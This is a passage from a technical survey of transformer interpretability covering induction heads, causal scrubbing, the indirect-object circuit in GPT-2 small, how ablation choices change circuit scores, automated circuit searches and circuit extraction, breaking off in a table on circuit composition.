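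An induction circuit is a natural first addition because it also predicts from pairs of neighbouring tokens, but takes those pairs from the current text. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) separated the two behaviours by design. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which some pairs followed fixed global statistics and others followed rules specific to one sequence. The model learned the global bigrams quickly and developed an induction head for the other pairs more slowly.

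What the "sum" should be needs pinning down before anyone runs the experiment. Heads add to the residual stream, so the obvious choice is to add logits. Let $P_b$ be the bigram distribution, let $c$ be the token that followed the current token earlier in the text, and suppose the induction circuit raises the logit of $c$ by $\alpha$. With $p = P_b(c)$, the prediction becomes

$$P'(c) = \frac{p\,e^{\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad P'(v) = \frac{P_b(v)}{Z} \ \text{ for } v \neq c, \qquad Z = 1 + p\,(e^{\alpha}-1)$$

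If $c$ comes next, its surprisal falls by $\alpha - \ln Z$. If another token comes next, that token's surprisal rises by $\ln Z$. The table gives examples for $\alpha = 4$, using invented bigram probabilities.

| Current token | What followed it earlier ($p$) | What follows now | Surprisal, bigrams only (nats) | Surprisal with induction added (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "D" | "urs" (0.001) | "urs" | 6.91 | 2.96 |
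| "urs" | "ley" (0.2) | "ley" | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| "the" | "cat" (0.002) | "garden" | 6.21 | 6.32 |
| "San" | "Francisco" (0.3) | "Diego" | 1.61 | 4.45 |
| "copper" | nothing, first appearance | "kettle" | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The biggest gains should come at the second and later appearances of pairs that are rare in general but repeated in this text, such as the pieces of an unusual surname. Pairs that the bigram subnetwork already predicts well have less room to improve. Predictions should not change for tokens whose predecessor is new to the text, which will include many tokens near the start of a document.

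The circuit should worsen predictions where a token has several successors in one text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "the", "San" and "New" as typical cases. If the earlier continuation recurs in a fraction $h$ of cases, the average gain is $h\alpha - \ln Z$, which is positive only when $h > \ln Z/\alpha$. This threshold is about 1% for "urs" after "D", but 71% for "Francisco" after "San", because the bigram subnetwork already favours "Francisco" and boosting it further makes the model badly overconfident.

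A different rule for combining the two parts would give different numbers. Averaging the bigram distribution with one that puts all its weight on $c$ would lower "urs" after "D" from 2.96 nats to 0.69, and "Diego" would rise only to 2.30. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) joins an induction head to stored bigram knowledge in a theoretical model, where the bigram knowledge enters as log-probabilities. These are never positive, so they can only lower a token's score, never raise it. That is consistent with adding logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it shows that "bigrams plus induction" isn't a complete specification.

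There are several ways for the experiment to fail, and they would mean different things:

- The researcher might add too little. Induction needs both of its heads, and when *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight of the early, previous-token kind from Pythia 1B, accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from 4.05% to zero. Even both kinds of head may not suffice. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found helper units outside the textbook circuit in small trained models.
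- The added heads might rely on features from parts that are still switched off. This would be the most informative failure, since revealing such dependence is the purpose of starting from a sparse base.
- The heads might work but at the wrong strength. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position before a head or MLP reads it, and with most of the model silent, one head's output could make up a much larger share of that vector than it does in the full model. The effective $\alpha$ would then differ from its usual value.

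To count as success, the changes should appear at the tokens identified in the table, including the predicted harm after "San", and should not appear when the same number of other heads is added instead. A fall in average loss would not be enough, because extra heads might help for reasons unrelated to induction.

No published work appears to have run this experiment, with induction or any other circuit. Researchers still mostly start from nothing and test the circuit alone. *Sparse Transformer* sets every neuron outside the circuit to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines sufficiency as the circuit alone reproducing the behaviour. The closest work may be *The Heuristic Core* (2024), which studies how pretrained language models learn to generalise about syntax. All the subnetworks it found in a model, whether or not they generalised, shared a set of attention heads that compute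 shallow features. The heads responsible for generalisation depended on the outputs of that shared set. This gives some support to the idea that complex behaviour builds on a simple core, but the study identified its core by comparing subnetworks, without specifying the core's behaviour in advance.

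## The induction-head explanation tested on a two-layer model

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the standard explanation of induction heads, which predict that whatever followed a token earlier in the text will follow it again. They gave the induction heads of a small model only the information that the explanation requires, and the heads kept 35% of their benefit. The researchers did not test the heads on top of a bigram subnetwork.

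### The standard explanation

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", treated here as having one token per word. The earlier head in the induction circuit, called a previous-token head, marks "sat" as following "cat". That mark becomes part of the key at "sat", where it matches the query that the later head, called the induction head, forms at the second "cat". The induction head therefore attends to "sat" and copies it through its value matrix.

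Once the second "sat" appears, the same steps favour "on", so the heads can repeat the whole sentence. They can do this even if the phrase does not occur in the training data. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token.

Olsson and colleagues described their earlier analysis of one- and two-layer attention-only models as a near-complete account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a two-layer model.

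Much of the supporting evidence came from ablation, which can't reveal a mistake about what information the heads use. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, for example, zeroing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic sequences, while removing as many other heads did little harm. This shows that the induction heads were necessary, but the result would be the same whatever information determined where they attended.

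### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of the explanation. A hypothesis specifies which inputs matter to each part of a model, and which property of them matters. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing any activation with one that is equivalent under the hypothesis should leave the average loss unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once.

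Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer for computing the loss.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters, pick another input that agrees on the relevant property. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 also exceeds 3.
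3. Fill in everything irrelevant from random inputs. C's output can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that A receives.
4. Run the network on this mixture, compute the loss against the original answer, and average over many repetitions.

Different parts of the network now receive different inputs, so the algorithm treats each path from input to output as having its own copy of the input. As in any resample ablation, the replacement activations are realistic, but they carry information about the right answer only where the hypothesis allows it.

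The induction experiments used a simpler version, in which the hypotheses specified only which inputs matter, not what property each one represents. The researchers therefore paired each text with another chosen at random and fed the second text into every path the hypothesis left out.

### The tokens and the zero point

The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers inspected attention patterns on ordinary text and identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They ran the tests on 300-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they had held out from training.

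They scored only predictions made from tokens after which induction tends to help. To choose these tokens, they compared bigram statistics with a simple induction rule. For a current token $A$ and a possible next token $B$, let $m$ be the number of earlier $A$s in the text that $B$ followed, and $n$ the number that something else followed. The rule gives

$$P_\beta(B\mid A)=\sigma\big(\ln P(B\mid A)-\ln P(\neg B\mid A)+\beta m-\beta n\big)$$

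where $P$ is the bigram probability, $\beta$ sets the strength of induction and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the rule beat bigrams by a small margin on average after a given $A$, that token went on the list. The researchers did not check whether induction helped on each occasion, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use it.

On these predictions, the full model had an average loss of 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a random other text raised it to 0.213. Each hypothesis then received the share of this 0.053 difference that it restored:

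$$\text{recovered}=\frac{0.213-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213-0.160}$$

A model scoring 0% is much less damaged than an empty model, because the other fourteen heads and the embeddings still process the correct text. The score therefore measures only how well a hypothesis explains the benefit of these two heads, rather than how well it explains the whole model.

### The first hypothesis and its repairs

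The standard explanation makes a separate prediction for each of the induction heads' three inputs. Values and queries should come only from the token embeddings, not from the first attention layer. Keys should come only from the previous-token head, and only from the token one position back. The researchers tested each prediction alone and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
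|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| 3. Let four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Return to 2, with a simple rule for three of those heads in the queries | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
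| 5. Add special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The researchers made the first repair after noticing that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. Such a head adds a predictable transformation of that token to the residual stream, and the induction heads could have learned to use this as well as the raw embedding. Other heads attend partly to the previous token and could contribute to the keys. The repair allowed these average effects but still took the attention patterns from the random text, and it added 27 points.

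The second repair allowed for longer matches. If the text contains "the black cat sat" and later "the black cat", three matching tokens are better evidence for "sat" than one. Letting both queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it added another 14 points.

Averaging attention patterns caused most of the remaining gap. Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At a second mention of "Democratic", for instance, one of them attends to both mentions. Copies of a token have the same embedding, so the head's output is much the same as if it attended only to the current position. But the copies fall in different places in each text, so the head's average attention pattern doesn't capture this behaviour at all. When these three heads and the previous-token head ran normally, the score rose to 91%.

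That hypothesis was less informative because it no longer described what the four heads do. In the query inputs only, the fourth version replaced the output of the three same-token heads with the output they would give if they attended only to the current position. It scored 86%, and the lower score is a reasonable tradeoff for a much more specific explanation. A hypothesis that everything matters would score 100% and explain nothing, so a score means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out.

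The last repair accounted for cases where the previous-token head does not attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips back from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". Sorting positions into typical and atypical brought the score to 89%. The researchers acknowledged that this grouping was crude, since the head does different things in different atypical cases. The remaining 11% was unexplained. Scores were lower on all tokens than on the selected ones.

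From the overall figure of 35% alone, the researchers could have told only that something was wrong. The separate score of 51% for queries showed where the biggest error was. They still had to guess what was missing from the explanation by looking at attention patterns, then use the test to check each guess.

The table also shows that errors compound. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For example, $0.90 \times 0.51 \times 0.79$ is about 36%. If that pattern held more widely, an explanation with ten parts, each 95% right, would recover only about 60%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to rebuild a model from many approximately understood parts.

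When Redwood's team asked some of the original researchers to guess the first score, their guesses were roughly right. The researchers had presented the two-head version as the minimal way to build an induction head and had noted that other heads match longer patterns. But a software bug had distorted their measurements of which heads in their own two-layer model read from which. The corrected figures showed that two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which is the kind of connection Redwood's second repair added.

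Studies of larger models also suggest that the matching is more complicated than the copying. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that early induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 mostly match identical tokens, while some later ones match rhyming line endings or words across languages. In the rhyming case they traced, the head differed from an ordinary induction head only in how it chose where to attend, and it copied in the same way. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B also take account of the tokens before the match. No one has tested the whole mechanism in comparable detail in models of this size. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that researchers often identify these heads in large models by their behaviour and then wrongly assume that they use the same mechanism as in small models.

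### When errors cancel

All of Redwood's scores compare average losses, so a hypothesis can make some predictions better and others worse without losing points. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, closed this loophole in a follow-up on the same two-layer model. They took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{full}}|\,\big]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\big|\,\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{patched}}]-\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{full}}]\,\big|$$

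On this measure, the standard explanation scored 28.2%. Adding the effects of other first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised the score to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%. These scores cover all tokens rather than the selected ones, so cancellation accounts for an unknown part of the difference between them and Redwood's figures.

Looking at individual tokens showed how the cancellation arises. One article mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction and therefore does better on "Jazz". In an average, this improvement would offset a real failure elsewhere.

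The same inspection showed that one of the two induction heads also raises the probability of tokens that appeared earlier, regardless of what came before them, apparently in proportion to how often such tokens tend to repeat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues named this parroting. Before they accounted for it, their hypothesis left 54% of the effect unexplained on repeats of uncommon tokens but only 24% on tokens chosen for induction. Part of the gap therefore came from this behaviour rather than from an error about induction. Accounting for parroting brought the score to 73.5%.

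*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a made-up example in which cancellation completely hides that a hypothesis is false. A program adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, cuts it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

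The researchers who developed the method replied that one could test a hypothesis with the most damaging replacements it permits instead of all of them together. This would catch the problem in the example, although a worst-case result gives less sense of how wrong a hypothesis is. They also defended using average loss, because KL divergence would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the model. This defence is sensible when the aim is to explain good performance, but much weaker when the aim is to copy the model.

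### Other false hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every text that mentions a festival also mentions music, a festival detector and a music detector pass the same tests. Nor can it distinguish two procedures with the same outputs, unless the hypothesis breaks them into steps. For positive numbers, checking whether $x_0 > x_1$ and checking whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ always give the same answer. One of the authors pointed out that the method can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis assigns their intermediate steps to different parts of the model.

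As with faithfulness scores, leaving out a part that works against the behaviour can raise the result, which can hide the omission of a helpful part. Redwood's researchers built an extreme example in which a false hypothesis improves performance. A model plays a guessing game at which it has no skill, and half the rounds are easy and half are hard. A right answer scores 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, while a wrong answer scores −1 and −20 respectively. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points per round.

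The false hypothesis is that the model's output in hard rounds represents the correct answer. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing replaces half of its hard-round refusals with easy-round guesses that happen to be correct, which raises the average to about 2.6. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes, but had not worked out how to combine hypotheses that divide the model's computation in incompatible ways.

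The percentage can be hard to interpret even when a hypothesis uses none of these loopholes. Redwood's team also tested an explanation of a small model that judges whether strings of brackets balance, and it recovered 72% of the loss. The resulting loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 that a program would get by ignoring the brackets and giving every string the same 26% chance of balancing. The score could still reach 72% because the floor paired the model's very confident answers with shuffled labels, which implies a loss of roughly 4.4. The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, since any error that scrubbing introduces greatly raises the loss of a model that confident. The induction scores do not have this problem, because their floor is a working model in which two heads receive the wrong information.

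Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that his biggest regret about the work was thinking he knew how to interpret its percentages. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he could not say whether an explanation with a much lower score lacked minor details or was useless. He also concluded that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and said that the project's negative results led Redwood to stop its interpretability research a few months later. Another researcher replied, however, that explanations of toy models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test.

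## Circuits for single tasks run on their own

Induction is one step that many behaviours may use. Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour, from input text to final prediction, in GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary web text. Their circuit for identifying indirect objects became the standard example of a circuit that works on its own, and most later methods for finding circuits use it as a test case.

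### The indirect-object circuit

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, using 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was 49%.

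The circuit solves the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. It uses 26 attention heads in seven classes, shown here roughly in the order they act.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
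| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Pass the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Take over when the name movers are missing |

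The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination. They first chose the logits as the destination and found the name movers and their negative counterparts. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued this way back to the input.

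They also checked what individual classes of heads do, such as whether the name movers copy names. They fed each name mover a name as if it had attended to nothing else. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Replacing the identity with that of a random name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position information, so that it pointed to "Mary", reduced the difference to −0.99, which means the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary". The induction heads supply part of this position signal. This function differs from copying the next token, so knowing what a head does in one task isn't enough to predict what it does in another.

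The circuit's recovery of 87% of the logit difference also depends on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running and did not explain. GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed all the layers after the first together.

### Backup heads and a smaller circuit that scores better

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing all three name movers, which they expected to destroy the behaviour. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name, and one of the negative name movers had switched to helping. They suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this.

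A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and only the clearest examples of the other classes, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. The 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. The smaller circuit is therefore better on faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out half the heads.

In the completeness tests, removing random heads or a whole class of heads produced large discrepancies in the simpler circuit but not in the full 26-head circuit. However, the greedy search found similarly large discrepancies in both. The sets with the largest discrepancies contained heads from several classes with no obvious common function, so the researchers could not say what the explanation was missing.

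### How the test changes the score

The 87% figure is an average from one version of the test. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed the test, most importantly in how it handled the connections between heads. Wang and colleagues had described which heads feed into which, but they ablated only whole heads outside the circuit when they tested it. So the previous-token heads could still send information straight to the name movers, although the circuit contains no such connection.

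When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%. At 150%, the circuit's odds for the right name are about 200 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 in the full model. Cutting an edge can strengthen the answer if the edge helped suppress it, for example as an input to a negative name mover.

The circuit scored lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. It also scored lower when ablating at every token position instead of following the positions in the circuit's description. It did consistently better on prompts that introduce the subject before the indirect object.

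The score also depended on how many sentences were used to compute the means. A handful of sentences per template reproduced the 87%, and larger samples gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Scores for single prompts varied widely, with some above 10,000%. These extreme values can arise when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If that difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2.4, the circuit scores 12,000%, even though its own logit difference is unremarkable.

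The score therefore depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but dividing for each prompt gives 67% and 300%, which average 183%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which is more stable but can hide mismatches on individual prompts, as in this example, where the circuit matches the model on neither prompt.

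Two other circuits were just as sensitive to how they were tested. A circuit for completing Python documentation in a small attention-only model had scored 58% accuracy, slightly above the full model's 56%. Its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted it to the token positions in its description. Another circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% with resample ablation, because the pasted activations came from an athlete in a different sport and steered the model to that sport. Mean ablation of the entire model gave about 33%, the accuracy of a random guess. This didn't refute the original study, which aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

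Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averages over indirect-object prompts already contain the information that a name should come next, whereas under zero ablation the circuit must compute that too. They agreed with a reader who argued that zero ablation is the right test for reproducing a behaviour from scratch. A mean over general web text would also work.

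### Automated searches

Finding the indirect-object circuit by hand took a great deal of work, and researchers have since automated the search. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, compared three approaches:

- ACDC is a greedy search. It ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the change that patching would make to the edge's value by the gradient of the output measure, so it treats the model as if it responded in a straight line.
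- Edge pruning learns a mask by gradient descent, much as Chang and Bergen did for their bigram subnetworks, but over connections instead of weights. Each mask value $z$ mixes the normal activation $y$ with one from a corrupted prompt, $\tilde{y}$, as $zy + (1-z)\tilde{y}$. At the end, each $z$ becomes 0 or 1.

They ran all three on indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, with circuits that kept about 3.4% of the edges. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model and the running time on one graphics card.

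| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues put the divergence from choosing between the two names at random at 0.69. Only edge pruning beat that here.

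The straight-line estimate can fail badly when the model's response is curved. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a variant, EAP-IG, that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the normal input. But no method is best in every case. On a copying task in the larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%.

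Edge pruning also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, on true-or-false logic puzzles. With written instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.9 million reached 79.25% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. But the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the puzzles. They differed more often than the accuracy gap of under 3 points suggests because some of the circuit's changed answers happened to be right. The researchers also warn that even a circuit that reproduced every output might misrepresent how the model computes them.

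### Circuits made of neurons

An attention head or a whole MLP layer can do many things, so a circuit built from them may be small but still hard to understand. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They scored each neuron with a gradient method that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed for the current input, then kept the highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablated the rest.

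About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence types with 40 test pairs each. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and the researchers counted each one separately at every token position, so 200 is a tiny fraction. This result is evidence against the common assumption that single neurons are too tangled to make compact circuits. But the circuits include only neurons as nodes, so the attention heads kept running, just as the MLP layers did for Wang and colleagues.

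The connections were much less compact, so identifying the 200 neurons that matter explains little about how they produce the answer. Reaching just over 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, they found 257 neurons with substantial influence and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. These experiments took place inside the full model, so they don't show what the 23 neurons could do alone.

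### Different circuits for the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the single circuit returned by an automated search is the model's mechanism for a task. They changed the words in the prompts while keeping the task the same. The task was induction: each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target.

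The tokens came from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a control that followed the natural frequencies. Running ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits.

A circuit found on one band usually worked on the others as well, although the circuits looked specialised because different bands gave different edges and the circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different edges that performed the same task.

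The researchers checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different parts. The same tests found differences in the circuits' structure and behaviour. This makes the negative result fairly convincing for copying, though the researchers didn't test whether different token positions, or different features within one head, handle rare and common words.

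Any of the interchangeable circuits might serve as a working part in a rebuilt model. But a list of edges from one run describes the mechanism poorly, since some of those edges remain only because of the order in which the search removed the others.

### Whether the score picks the better circuit

If many circuits can do a task, researchers need a score to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the usual score leads to the wrong choice. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, scoring faithfulness by KL divergence from the full model on one set of prompts. On a separate set, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, mistakes included, with resample ablation outside the circuit. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they counted correct answers instead. They considered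 a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on the second measure.

They ran four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. Ten tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain a specified circuit, so the true mechanism is known. The other four came from published circuits in ordinary language models. For these four, the table shows the share of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from following the score in those pairs. Edge-SP is another method that learns a mask over edges.

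| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Between 13% and 24% of pairs were misranked, but with resample ablation the wrong choice lost at most about 2 points on average. Some disagreement is inevitable because KL divergence compares whole distributions, while the second measure covers only the answer. A circuit can therefore be closer to the model on one measure and further from it on the other.

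The results for zero ablation are harder to dismiss. The researchers also altered known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. In one InterpBench model, the altered circuit scored better than the true circuit in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation. In those cases, the altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the true circuit did. Under resample ablation, the altered circuit scored better only 1.1% of the time, and the difference in behaviour was negligible.

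Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals. The parts inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, so ablation changes the conditions under which they work, and a circuit may score well because it tolerates those conditions. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 cases it was enough to restore signals at about 5% of the places where they enter, often the inputs to a single component.

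That is decent evidence for their explanation, although trying up to 50 sets of signals per pair made success easier. Their measure of behaviour also comes from ablated runs, so it can't show how a circuit behaves in the intact model.

The published indirect-object circuit matched the full model's answer on 99% of held-out prompts, even though its logit differences vary widely. The published Python documentation circuit did so on only 34%, and several automated searches found circuits of the same size that did slightly better.

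### Extracting a circuit as a smaller model

In all these tests, the ablated parts stay in memory and the software only overwrites their outputs. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo removed such parts entirely to get a smaller model that does one task without further training.

Their method goes through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, mean-ablating each head or MLP layer in turn and measuring how much the KL divergence from the original model rises. If the rise is below a threshold, the method deletes the part and substitutes its average output, a constant vector. They tested the method on predicting indirect objects, the last letter of three-letter acronyms, and a later end year for a war that began in, say, 1732.

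| Task | Parameters removed, heads only | Accuracy | Parameters removed, heads and MLPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 32.9% | 99.9% | 63.7% | 78.6% |
| Indirect objects | 28.7% | 100% | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| Later year | 32.7% | 100% | 82.8% | 99.8% |

The largest reduction, 82.77%, leaves roughly two attention heads and three MLP layers. The percentages exclude the embeddings, which hold about a third of GPT-2 small's parameters and stay in place. With the embeddings included, the extracted model is a little less than half the size of the original.

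These models keep few of the heads that researchers had identified by hand. The smaller indirect-object model contains about 36% of them, and the smaller later-year model 25%. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that many of the missing heads contribute very little, or that their average output is a good enough substitute. The extracted indirect-object model gets the right answer almost every time, but it isn't a copy of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described.

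The circuit's accuracy depends heavily on the constants that replace deleted parts. When the researchers used zeros on the acronym task, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. With averages, they could remove 33% and keep perfect accuracy. Each average is a vector computed from acronym prompts, and together these vectors can give the remaining parts information about the kind of text they are processing.

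### What narrow prompts leave out

A good score on template prompts doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on slightly different text. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict one failure of the full model. Since the circuit finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse the model. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra mention of John did not hurt performance. The correct prediction supports the explanation, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

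Even within the original task, a good average score can hide inputs on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which published circuits diverge most from the full model. The indirect-object and Python documentation circuits behaved differently from the model on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

The scores also cover very little of what the model does with each prompt. The indirect-object score compares only two names at the end of a sentence, where GPT-2 small gives about half its probability to something other than the right name, and it ignores the predictions at all earlier words. These omissions are sensible for studying one mechanism, but they mean that such scores can't be added up to give a share of the model's loss on ordinary text, however many are collected.

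Adding one of these circuits to a bigram subnetwork would be a much harder test than any it has passed so far. The subnetwork sets the other weights to zero, so the circuit would lose the averages that indicate a name should come next and the MLP layers that Wang and colleagues left running. GPT-2 small can't do the task without its later MLP layers, so the 26 heads would almost certainly fail unless researchers also found and added the necessary parts of those layers.

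## Combining the circuits of several tasks

Each circuit described so far handles one task, but a rebuilt model would have to run many at once. Chang and Bergen's proposal assumes that two circuits running together produce the sum of their behaviours. Few researchers have tested this, and the results are mixed.

### Joining circuits by set union

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. It has about 58 million parameters and consists of an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Each prompt contains the name of an operation and the symbols to edit. Four operations take two strings and either join them or drop one. The other six take a single string, and the table shows what they do to A B C D.

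| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
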